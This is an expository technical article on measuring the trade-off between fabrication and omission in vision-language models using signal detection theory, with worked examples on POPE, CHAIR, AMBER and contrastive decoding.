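# The trade-off between fabrication and omission when steering vision-language models

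## Two kinds of error and the theory that relates them

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and text as input and produces text. Researchers commonly test these models on image captioning, where the user asks for a description of a picture, and visual question answering, where the user asks a question about a picture, such as "Is there a dog on the sofa?" Most of these models have two main parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and a language decoder turns those numbers and the user's words into a reply. *NoLan* (2026), a paper on reducing false descriptions, examines the two parts separately.

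A vision-language model can make two kinds of error about an image. Fabrication is asserting content that the image does not contain, and omission is failing to report content that it does contain. For example, suppose a photograph of a kitchen counter shows a kettle, a bowl of lemons and a small knife half under a cloth, but no cup. If a model describes it as "a kettle and a cup next to a bowl of lemons", the cup is a fabrication and the knife is an omission. The model can make the same errors in question answering if it answers "Yes" to "Is there a cup?" and "No" to "Is there a knife?"

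Researchers usually call fabrication "hallucination". *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) recounts that early work dealt with objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks, and later work added wrong attributes, wrong relations between objects and inaccuracies of any type. Omission has no equally familiar name. It is also easier to overlook, because a caption that only leaves out an object contains no false statement for a checker to catch.

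Many proposed remedies for fabrication are forms of steering, which means changes an operator makes while the model runs, without retraining it, to push its outputs in a chosen direction. The operator may reword the prompt, alter the scores the model uses to pick its next word, or add a vector to the model's internal activations, as Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) did with text-only language models in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. A steered model that fabricates less may have better evidence about the image, or it may simply assert less. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities.

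### Evidence, a threshold and four outcomes

The theory concerns decisions between two states of the world when the evidence is uncertain. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what sounds like footsteps and must decide whether somebody is coming. Every clue (the sound, a faint outline, a trace of perfume) contributes to a single number, the strength of the evidence.

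When a vision-language model must say whether a picture contains a cup, a natural candidate for this number is the yes/no margin, which is the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No", in log-odds. For pictures without a cup, the margin will usually be low, but a rounded kettle handle or the kind of kitchen scene that often includes cups may raise it. For pictures with a cup, the margin will be higher on average, though it may be very low if the cup is dark or half-hidden. The two distributions of margins therefore overlap.

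Because they overlap, no rule based on this evidence can get every case right. The theory assumes that the model answers "Yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold and "No" otherwise. Four outcomes are then possible.

| | Model reports the item | Model does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Item is in the image | Hit | Miss (omission) |
| Item is not in the image | False alarm (fabrication) | Correct rejection |

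Two numbers describe all four cells. The hit rate, H, is the share of present items that the model reports as present, so the omission rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of absent items that the model reports as present. Raising the threshold lowers both rates and lowering it raises both, so raising H while reducing F requires reducing the overlap between the distributions (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

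### The measures

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the means of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two means, in the same units. A tester can compute both from the two observed rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the model cannot tell present from absent items. At a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 corresponds to about 69% correct answers, a d′ of 2 to 84% and a d′ of 3 to 93%. A positive c means the model is conservative, asserting only on strong evidence, and a negative c means it is liberal.

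The sign and zero point of c differ between texts. Landy measures the threshold from the mean of the absent items instead of from the midpoint. In the encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) gives the formula without the minus sign and uses that version in the tables, so a negative value there is conservative.

A third measure, β, expresses the same threshold as a likelihood ratio, which is the height of the curve for present items divided by the height of the curve for absent items at the threshold. When the threshold is where the curves cross, β equals 1 and c equals 0. The natural logarithm of β is c multiplied by d′, or equivalently ½[z(F)² − z(H)²]. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, many authors now prefer c for describing bias because a change in d′ alters β but not c. β is useful for deriving the threshold from the harm each error does.

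The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots H against F as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other while the evidence stays the same. It runs from the corner where the model asserts nothing to the corner where it asserts everything. Sensitivity determines which curve a model is on, and the criterion determines its operating point, the pair of error rates at which a deployed model runs. The area under the curve summarises sensitivity independently of any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen present item produces more evidence than a randomly chosen absent one, and under the standard assumptions it equals Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z.

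The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A cautious model can easily produce such a rate on a short test. The usual fix is the loglinear correction, which adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false-alarm count, and 1 to both the number of present items and the number of absent items, before the rates are computed. Its advocates apply it whether or not an extreme rate occurs, as does *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which tests whether models can tell that two photographs show the same individual animal.

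The correction makes d′ computable, but it does not supply the missing information. Suppose a model finds 45 of 50 present objects and fabricates none of 50 absent ones. The corrected rates are 0.892 and 0.0098, and d′ is about 3.6. If the test has ten times as many questions and the model again finds 90% of the present objects and fabricates none of the absent ones, d′ rises to about 4.4, mainly because there are more questions.

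### Fewer fabrications from the same evidence

Consider a model with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10. The corresponding z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so

d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.12 and c = −½(0.84 − 1.28) ≈ 0.22.

The model is slightly conservative. In a test with 1,000 present and 1,000 absent items, it would commit 200 omissions and 100 fabrications. Suppose an operator steers it so that c rises to 0.80 while d′ stays at 2.12. Then z(H) = d′/2 − c ≈ 0.26 and z(F) = −d′/2 − c ≈ −1.86, which gives H ≈ 0.60 and F ≈ 0.03. On the same test, the model would commit about 397 omissions and 31 fabrications. Fabrications fall by about two thirds and omissions about double, although the model's evidence about the images is no better.

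The table places these two operating points among others on the same ROC curve.

| Criterion c | Hit rate H | Omission rate | False-alarm rate F | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 5.5 |

At the last setting, the model asserts an item only if the evidence is at least 5.5 times as likely to come from a present item as from an absent one. On a benchmark that counted only fabrications, the move from the third row to the fourth would look like a large improvement. Plain accuracy, with equal numbers of present and absent items, would fall from 85% to about 79%. Sensitivity is the same in both rows, but neither measure would show this.

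Accuracy misleads in other ways too. Wixted compares two hypothetical people in a memory test for faces, one with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, the other with 0.98 and 0.50. Their accuracies are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2, and they differ only in how readily they call a face familiar. Models with similar accuracy can also make opposite errors. In a test of when language models should call an external tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b had a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The sensible adjustment is to make gemma-2-9b call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

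### The assumptions and what happens when they fail

The formulas assume that the evidence lies on one axis, that both distributions are normal, and that they have the same variance. Swets, who helped to develop the theory, argued that replacing it with a simpler accuracy score does not avoid assumptions, because every such score implies a model of how decisions arise. The practical question is how far the data can depart from each assumption before the formulas become unreliable.

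Equal variance is the assumption most likely to fail. If a tester plots an ROC curve with both axes in z units, normal distributions produce a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the absent items divided by that of the present items, so equal variance gives a slope of 1. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected curves from perception, memory, medical imaging, weather forecasting and other fields, and found that straight lines fitted well but that the slopes generally ran from 0.5 to 1.5. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, asked three text-only language models trivia and other factual questions, and used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence that it was correct. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature (the setting that controls how randomly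 a model picks its words), and as low as 0.52.

When the slope is below 1, a steering method that only makes a model more reluctant to report items as present can appear to improve its perception. For example, if the absent items have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the present items have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.67, the slope is 0.6. A threshold at 1 gives H ≈ 0.73 and F ≈ 0.16, and the formula returns a d′ of 1.6. A threshold at 2 gives H = 0.50 and F ≈ 0.02, and the formula returns 2.0. The evidence is identical in both cases, but a stricter threshold inflates d′ whenever present items vary more than absent ones.

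The remedy is to measure more than one point on the curve. A single run of yes/no answers yields only one pair of rates, which is not enough to estimate a slope. Graded responses yield many pairs, and a model's yes/no margin can serve as a graded response. The area under the curve is Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)), where the slope and intercept are those of the fitted line. In the example just given, the intercept is 1.2 and the area is about 0.85 wherever the threshold lies.

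Unequal variance also means that a single threshold on the evidence no longer corresponds to a single threshold on the likelihood ratio. The curves cross twice, so both very low and very high evidence come more often from the distribution with the larger spread. An ideal observer would say "Yes" at both ends of the scale. Swets regarded this as a real problem for the theory but noted that the distortions are usually small and lie at the edges of the graph.

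The assumption of normality is less strict. Some evidence is clearly not normal, such as Landy's example of the number of photons a few receptors in the eye catch in dim light. But the ROC curve depends only on how the evidence ranks the items, so stretching the scale without changing their order leaves the curve unchanged. The method therefore works for any pair of distributions that the same stretching would make normal. If no such stretching exists, d′ again varies with the threshold, and the measured curve and its area are safer summaries.

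Threshold theories are a more radical alternative, in which the evidence is not graded at all. The observer is either in a "detect" state or a "no-detect" state, and sometimes guesses. Landy shows that one such model predicts an ROC made of two straight segments instead of a smooth curve. Swets knew of no empirical curve that supported such a form, but that survey covered people, pigeons and diagnostic systems, and a vision-language model might in principle behave differently.

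The assumption of a single axis causes the most trouble with captions. A yes/no question names an object and forces a decision about it, but a request for a caption usually doesn't. The model may leave out a knife because the evidence was weak, because the user wanted one sentence, or because captions in its training data seldom mention cutlery. A d′ computed from captions therefore reflects both perception and habits of description. The words the model has already written also affect the ones that follow, so changing a setting can alter the evidence as well as the threshold. Cacioli found a related effect with temperature, which changes the answer itself as well as the confidence in it. Changing the temperature shifted both the criterion and the measured sensitivity.

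For the same reason, an omission does not prove that the model lacked the evidence. Schmidt (2013), in *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds*, made this argument about experiments on unconscious perception, in which researchers had taken the answer "not seen" literally. The answer means only that the evidence fell short of the person's criterion. *NoLan* reports a parallel result for fabrication. In cases where the model LLaVA-1.5 had fabricated an object, its vision encoder, tested alone, could tell with high accuracy whether the object was there. Useful evidence can exist inside a model without being reflected in its answer, and a d′ computed from answers describes the whole process from image to text.

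The midpoint from which c is measured depends on the items in the test. If a tester asks about absent cups only in kitchens, where cups are likely, the evidence for absent items rises, and the same model with the same threshold scores as more liberal. Dong and colleagues conclude that values of c from different benchmarks have no common zero. Comparing a model before and after steering on the same items avoids this problem.

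### From flashes of light to language models

The idea that perception is a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner's work on sensation in 1860. Signal detection theory took shape in the early 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors, and their colleague Wilson Tanner applied the results to human perception. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed how people detect light signals against a uniform light background. Swets later credited the paper with the direct way of tracing an ROC curve, which is to have the same observer adopt a different criterion in each group of trials. In a companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), the two reported that observers tend towards the behaviour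 that maximises their expected gain. David Green and John Swets set out the general theory in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), which remains the standard reference.

Other fields adopted the theory because they also needed to distinguish perceiving better from asserting more. Hypnosis sometimes improves recall, but it also increases the number of false memories, so a count of correct recollections cannot establish that memory has improved. Radiologists were disturbed that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, until they learned that the disagreement was partly due to different response biases.

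Researchers have recently applied the same formulas to language models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the "Yes". *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) reports a bias in vision-language models, which tended to answer that an optical illusion was present whether or not the experimenters had altered the image to remove it. In detection terms, their criterion was liberal, and to the extent that they said "Yes" equally often to both versions, their sensitivity was close to zero. The paper's tentative explanation is an imbalance in the training data.

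Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, use the theory to explain hallucination in general. A model often faces partial, conflicting or missing evidence and must either assert something or abstain. It may hallucinate because it cannot tell when it has enough evidence, which is a failure of sensitivity, or because its criterion is too liberal. A model whose criterion is too conservative abstains even when the evidence is sufficient. Their "signal" is the presence of enough evidence to justify an answer, which is hard to establish for an open question. This is simpler with images, since the cup is either on the counter or not.

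The account proposes a way to measure models but includes no measurements, so it leaves open how much of any given model's fabrication is due to its criterion. This matters for the choice of remedy. If a model fabricates because its criterion is too liberal, steering can correct it with a predictable increase in omissions. If its sensitivity is poor, a higher threshold can still reduce fabrications, but the model then omits more than a better model would at the same false-alarm rate. With a d′ of 1 instead of 2.12, for example, an F of 0.03 leaves H at about 0.19 instead of 0.60. The lasting remedy in that case is better evidence. A tester can distinguish the two cases only by asking about things that are in the image as well as things that are not.

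## Counting both errors in answers and captions

### Yes/no questions about objects

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a standard test that asks about both present and absent objects. It uses 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have marked objects from 80 categories. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects the annotators had marked and three about objects they had not. A model that always says "Yes" therefore gets half the answers right. Three of the five models tested answered "Yes" to more than 95% of the questions.

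POPE has three versions, or splits, of 3,000 questions each, which differ only in how the absent objects are chosen. The random split uses objects drawn at random. The popular split uses the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but missing from the photograph. The adversarial split uses missing objects that often occur with the things in the photograph, so a desk with a laptop and a mouse may lead to a question about a keyboard. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a larger version that adds photographs from two other datasets and has 27,000 questions.

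Papers that use POPE report accuracy, A, and often the yes-rate, Y, which is the share of all questions that the model answers with "Yes". On a balanced set, these two numbers are enough to recover the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Half of the questions concern present objects, and the model gets a share H of them right. The other half concern absent objects, and it gets a share 1 − F of those right. So

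A = ½H + ½(1 − F)

Y = ½H + ½F

Adding the two equations gives A + Y = H + ½, and subtracting the first from the second gives Y − A = F − ½. Therefore

H = A + Y − ½

F = Y − A + ½

The table applies this to the figures that Li and colleagues published for InstructBLIP, the best of their five models.

| Split | A | Y | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 2.5 | −0.29 |
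| Popular | 0.814 | 0.626 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.53 |
| Adversarial | 0.744 | 0.690 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 1.6 | −0.68 |

The false-alarm rate nearly triples, but the hit rate hardly changes because the questions about present objects are the same in every split. The threshold may not have moved even though the criterion c looks more liberal from row to row, because c has a different zero point in each split.

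The conversion works only if every reply is a clear "Yes" or "No" and half of the objects are present. If a share π is present instead, the formulas become H = (A + Y − 1 + π)/(2π) and F = (Y − A + 1 − π)/(2(1 − π)).

### What accuracy hides

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, ran 17 open-weight models on POPE. Two InternVL2.5 models, with 26 and 78 billion parameters, had almost the same accuracy averaged over the three splits, 89.5% and 89.4%. The smaller one omitted 98 of the 1,500 present objects and fabricated about 217 of the 1,500 absent ones. The larger one omitted 254 and fabricated 64. Their d′ values are also close, at about 2.6 and 2.7, but c is −0.23 for the smaller model and +0.38 for the larger. Someone who cares mainly about fabrication would strongly prefer the larger model, but couldn't learn this from the accuracy figures.

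The F1 score, which Li and colleagues chose as POPE's main measure, does not solve the problem. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of asserted items that are present) and recall (which equals H). Without using the image at all, a model that always answers "Yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, from a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while a model that always answers "No" gets an F1 of 0.

Newer and stronger models show the same pattern. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a psychological experiment on false memory to video. They showed each model clips of an action with a decisive moment, such as a shoe leaving a person's foot, and cut that moment out of half the clips. Then they showed the model a frame of the moment and asked whether it had appeared. Qwen2.5-72B was right 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, and both had a d′ of 0.51. But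 Qwen's criterion was +0.08 and Gemini's was −0.70. Gemini answered yes for 83% of the frames that had appeared and 67% of those that had not, compared with 57% and 37% for Qwen.

The test used only 30 clips of each kind per model. Even if the clips are independent, the standard error of each d′ is roughly 0.35, so the exact tie is partly luck and neither model is clearly better than chance. The difference in c is more reliable, at about three times its standard error.

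*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found equally large differences in criterion among models with much higher sensitivity. The study gave 19 models 66 real photographs and 132 AI-generated portraits in June and July 2026. Answering "AI" was a hit for a generated portrait and a false alarm for a real photograph. The criteria ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which called 68% of the real photographs AI, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which called nearly every image real. Adults who had judged the same portraits had criteria near zero at every age.

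The two best models in this test show how a biased criterion can lower accuracy even when sensitivity is high. Claude Fable 5 had the highest sensitivity, with a d′ of 3.41, against 3.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its balanced accuracy, which gives real and generated portraits equal weight, was only 88.6%, against 92.8% for Sol. Fable 5 caught every generated portrait but also flagged 23% of the real ones (c = −0.97), while Sol was moderately biased toward calling portraits real (c = +0.44). With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, Fable 5's balanced accuracy would be about 96% by the standard formula.

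Fable 5's d′ needs some caution because its hit rate was exactly 1, so the value depends on the loglinear correction and the number of portraits in the test. The results also depend on the four labelled example portraits each model saw first. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five other sets of examples, the top two models averaged 91.9% and 92.1%. The wide spread of criteria across the 19 models is better supported than the ranking of the top two.

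### Counting objects in captions

Captions need different measures, because the model chooses what to mention. The most common one is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the objects that annotators found in the image. CHAIR has a per-mention and a per-sentence form:

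CHAIRᵢ = fabricated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = sentences with at least one fabricated object / all sentences

CHAIRᵢ is therefore 1 minus precision. Later work applies CHAIRₛ to whole captions, which may contain many sentences.

Neither form of CHAIR measures omission, so a tester also needs object recall, the share of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. The kitchen counter from the previous section has a kettle, a bowl, lemons, a knife and a cloth. The caption "a kettle and a cup next to a bowl of lemons" mentions four objects, and one of them, the cup, is fabricated, so CHAIRᵢ is 25%. It mentions three of the five objects present, so recall is 60%. If the model had written only "a kettle", CHAIRᵢ would fall to 0% and recall to 20%.

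Rohrbach and colleagues knew that CHAIR counts fabricated objects but not missed ones. They argued that captions are summaries and need not list everything, but also called for measures that account for missed salient objects. One of their experiments, which blocked a captioning model from using words for objects that were not in the image, shows why. For one photograph, the original caption was "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee". The animal was not a cat, but the frisbee was real. The restricted model wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground", which removed the fabrication but also omitted the frisbee.

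*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a later benchmark, reports both errors. It has 1,004 images annotated for 337 kinds of object. It prompts each model with "Describe this image" and summarises the captions with four numbers.

| Measure | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Fabricated objects ÷ all objects mentioned | Fabrication |
| Cover | Annotated objects mentioned ÷ all annotated objects | Recall, so 1 − Cover is the omission rate |
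| Hal | Share of captions with at least one fabricated object | Fabrication |
| Cog | Mentions of absent objects that annotators had listed as tempting ÷ all objects mentioned | Fabrication suggested by the scene |

Researchers still use CHAIR and AMBER, for example in *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026). Many such papers quote a single AMBER Score, which averages 1 − CHAIR with an F1 score from a separate set of yes/no questions. This score leaves out Cover, so readers need to check the Cover column separately.

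For the yes/no part of AMBER, Wang and colleagues compute precision and recall with "No" as the positive answer, so their "recall" is 1 − F, whereas in POPE it is H. All 4,924 of AMBER's questions about whether an object exists concern absent objects, so a model that always says "No" would get every one right, and a hit rate can't be computed from them.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that CHAIR on COCO pools the mentions from all captions, while AMBER computes a score for each image and averages the scores. Suppose one caption mentions two objects, another mentions ten, and each contains one fabrication. The pooled score is 2/12, or 17%, while the average of the two captions' scores, 50% and 10%, is 30%. AMBER's method therefore gives an error more weight in a short caption than in a long one.

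### Why captions have no false-alarm rate

Calculating the false-alarm rate, F, requires a known number of absent items. In a yes/no test, the tester chooses these items and can count them. But a caption of a kitchen correctly leaves out elephants, submarines and an unlimited number of other things, so the number of correct rejections is undefined, and so is F.

If a tester tries to fix this by counting only the categories in the benchmark, the result depends on the size of the vocabulary. If an image contains three objects and the caption fabricates one, F is 1/77, or 1.3%, with COCO's 80 categories and 1/334, or 0.3%, with AMBER's 337. For the same caption and hit rate, d′ would be about 0.5 higher with AMBER's vocabulary.

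Precision and recall avoid the problem because neither uses correct rejections. Another option is to plot recall against the number of fabricated objects per image. Radiologists use this approach, called free-response ROC analysis, when a reader may mark any number of suspicious spots on a scan. The advantage of fabrications per image over precision is that it stays the same when a correct mention is added to a caption, whereas precision rises even if every fabrication remains.

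Precision has another property that matters even for yes/no answers. It depends on how common the objects are. If a share π of the items is present, then

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

For a model with H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, the results are as follows.

| Share of items present | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 25% | 73% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 5% | 30% |

The model and its threshold are the same in every row. When the object is present in 50% of questions, as in POPE, about one assertion in nine is false. At 10%, more than half are false. The last row applies to an operator who asks about all 80 COCO categories in a photograph that contains four of them, and who can expect about three correct reports and eight false ones. A precision figure from a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search for rare objects, where the operator would need a much stricter threshold.

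### Vocabulary, annotation and length

All these measures depend on a list of objects and on correct human annotations of the images. COCO has categories for bowls, cups and knives but not for kettles, lemons or cloths. If a tester scores the kitchen caption with COCO's vocabulary, only the cup and the bowl count as mentions, and only the bowl and the knife count as present. CHAIRᵢ rises from 25% to 50% and recall falls from 60% to 50%. On other images the limited vocabulary makes a caption look more accurate than it is, because a fabricated kettle would not count.

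The program must also match words to categories. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes that without a list of synonyms, the program would count "dog" as a fabrication if the reference caption said "puppy". Rohrbach and colleagues had to stop their program from counting "hot dog" as a dog. Wang and colleagues report that theirs could count the colour "orange" as a fruit and the "water" in "water bottle" as fabricated water.

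When annotations are missing, correct mentions are counted as fabrications. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people re-annotate the 5,000 images of COCO's validation set. The number of marked objects rose by 40%, partly because the new annotation treats groups of objects differently. Experts who checked a sample found that the original annotators had missed about 13% of visible objects. Most of the missing objects were small, so models that describe fine detail are especially disadvantaged. The effect on a test like POPE is smaller than these figures suggest, because missing a fifth person in a crowd does not change the answer to "Is there a person in the image?"

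Neuhaus and Hein checked POPE's labels by relabelling its 500 photographs. Of the "Yes" labels, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "No" labels. Annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle, for example, and parsley as broccoli. Many answers counted as omissions were therefore correct.

The corrections change the comparison between the two InternVL2.5 models. The omission rate falls from 6.5% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 17% to 6.6% for the larger. Their accuracies, which had been equal, become 91.6% and 94.9%. The smaller model drops from first to tenth place by F1, and the larger rises from twelfth to second. Wrong "Yes" labels reward a model for saying "Yes", so the old labels had favoured the more liberal model. (About 43% of the objects are present in the corrected set, so the conversion from accuracy and yes-rate needs the general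 formula.)

With strong systems, errors in the labels can outnumber the model's own. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method that lets a model answer early when one view of the image is enough, checked 234 early answers that POPE had marked wrong. With corrected labels, 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous questions, and 56 were real errors.

Automatic annotation is cheaper than human labeling, but it changes the test. When Li and colleagues built POPE questions from a segmentation program's output instead of human labels, InstructBLIP's false-alarm rate on the adversarial split rose from 45% to 71%. They attribute the lower scores to the program dividing the image more finely than the human labels do.

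Caption length affects both errors. Li and colleagues asked models either to "Generate a short caption of the image" or to "Provide a brief description of the given image". The requests mean nearly the same, but mPLUG-Owl's average caption grew from 36 words to 99, and its CHAIRᵢ rose from 14.8% to 30.2%. InstructBLIP had by far the lowest scores, around 2.5%, but its captions were about eight words long. Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear link between length and fabrication, but the captions they studied averaged about nine words. Wang and colleagues cut captions off at different points and found that Cover and Hal both tended to rise with length.

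Captions with more mentions tend to score worse on CHAIRₛ and Hal partly because they have more chances to include a fabrication. If each mention independently has a 5% chance of being fabricated, a caption with three mentions has a 14% chance of containing at least one fabrication, and a caption with ten has a 40% chance. CHAIRₛ and Hal would nearly triple even though precision is the same. This probably explains why GPT-4V did better than Qwen-VL on AMBER's CHAIR (4.6% against 5.5%) but worse on Hal (31% against 24%). GPT-4V also mentioned far more of what was in the images, with a Cover of 67% against 49%.

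Yes/no questions avoid the problem of length, but they cannot replace captions. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects about which it answered "No", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only 5 of 1,445. But a model may correctly answer "Yes" about an object and still leave it out of its caption.

### Comparing two methods fairly

Most papers on reducing fabrication compare one setting of the new method with one setting of the original model. If fabrications and omissions both fall, the new method is better at those settings. Usually one falls and the other rises, so readers cannot tell from two points whether the method improved the evidence or only moved the threshold. Comparing d′ helps, but as the previous section showed, a stricter threshold alone can raise d′ when the variances are unequal.

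To compare methods fairly, testers need to vary each method's setting over its whole range and compare one error rate at settings where the other is equal. For yes/no answers, they can do this with any model whose word scores are available by moving the threshold on the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores. This includes the original model, which papers often leave at its default threshold.

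Suppose the original model has H = 0.80 and F = 0.10, and the new method has H = 0.70 and F = 0.03, so the new method fabricates less but omits more. Under the assumptions of the previous section, raising the original model's threshold until its F is also 0.03 lowers its hit rate to about 0.60. At the same rate of fabrication, the new method therefore finds about ten more of every hundred objects present, which is a real improvement. If it had found only 60, raising the original model's threshold would have achieved the same result.

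If a method has no adjustable setting, the tester can check whether its single point lies above the original model's ROC curve. The point should also lie above any straight line between two points on that curve, because an operator can reach every point on such a line by choosing at random between two thresholds. When two methods' curves cross, one is better at low rates of fabrication and the other at high rates, so the tester should compare them at the fabrication rate the application requires.

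Testers should choose the settings on one set of images and measure the results on another, or they may pick a threshold that happens to suit the test. The differences between methods must also exceed the noise. With 1,500 absent objects, a false-alarm rate of 3% has a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, and somewhat more if errors on the same photograph tend to occur together. Running both methods on the same questions reduces the noise in the difference between them.

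To compare captioning methods, the tester can vary each method's strength or output length until recall matches, then compare fabrications per image. Matching only length is weaker, because a model can fill the same number of words with vague statements that mention few objects. A combined score such as F1 cannot replace matching recall, because it fixes the relative weight of the two errors in advance. Two captioning methods with the same F1 can differ as much as the two InternVL2.5 models did at the same accuracy. *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) reports F1 beside CHAIR and marks some of the CHAIR scores as potentially unreliable, which is still more informative than reporting CHAIR alone.

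## Contrastive decoding moves the yes/no threshold

Contrastive decoding steers a model by changing the scores it uses to pick its next word. The model processes the same request twice, once with the real input and once with a degraded version, and the software subtracts part of the second set of scores from the first. Researchers first used the method, which needs no training, with text-only models, then adapted it to reduce fabrication in vision-language models. But on yes/no questions, its best-known version usually makes models answer "Yes" more often, so they omit less and fabricate more.

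### The subtraction and the reasoning behind it

At each step, a model gives every word in its vocabulary a score. If s is a word's score with the real input and s* its score with the degraded input, contrastive decoding replaces s with

(1 + α)s − αs* = s + α(s − s*)

The strength α is usually 1. A word's score rises if the real input supports the word more than the degraded input does. Suppose a model describing the kitchen counter is about to name the object beside the kettle. With the real photograph, "cup" scores 5.0 and "bowl" 4.8, so the model would fabricate a cup. With a degraded photograph, "cup" scores 4.5 and "bowl" only 3.0. At α = 1, the new scores are 5.5 for "cup" and 6.6 for "bowl", and the model correctly writes "bowl".

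The subtraction can also promote absurd words, because a word with a low score gains if its score with the degraded input is even lower. To prevent this, a plausibility cut-off discards every word whose probability with the real input is less than β times that of the most likely word. A common setting is β = 0.1.

The three variants that critics have studied most differ in how they degrade the input. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which adds random noise to the image. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which keeps the image but puts a misleading role before the request, such as "You are a confused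 object detector". *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024) introduced SID, which leaves the image and the request unchanged but, after the first few layers of the language decoder, keeps only the pieces of the image that the model has attended to least.

The inventors expected the degraded pass to contain mostly fabrications. When Leng and colleagues added noise to a picture of a black banana, the word "black" became less likely and "yellow" and "green" more likely. Noise also made models fabricate more objects that are common in training photographs or often appear beside a dining table. With less visual information, the models' output apparently depended more on what such scenes usually contain. Subtracting those expectations should leave what the image shows. Wang, Pan and colleagues made the same argument for misleading instructions, which they found increased fabrication.

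### What the subtraction does to a yes/no answer

For a yes/no question, only the yes/no margin m (the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No") matters. The model answers "Yes" when m is above 0, unless it picks its answer at random. If m* is the margin in the degraded pass, contrastive decoding changes the margin to

m + αΔ, where Δ = m − m*

Suppose first that Δ has the same value, b, for every question. The model then answers "Yes" whenever m is above −αb. The margins for present and absent objects move by the same amount, so the distance between the two distributions, their spread and the order of the questions stay the same. The ROC curve and d′ therefore don't change, and only the criterion moves. If b is positive, the model becomes more liberal. With b = 0.84 and α = 1, a question with a margin of −0.5 changes from "No" to "Yes" whether or not the object is present.

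A gain in sensitivity requires a shift that differs between present and absent objects. The inventors' reasoning implies such a shift. Suppose the margin is the sum of e, the evidence from the image, and p, the model's expectation about such scenes. If degradation removed e and left p intact, the new margin would be

(1 + α)(e + p) − αp = (1 + α)e + p

At α = 1, the image would count twice as much relative to the expectation. This would help with a cup absent from a kitchen, where e is low but p is high.

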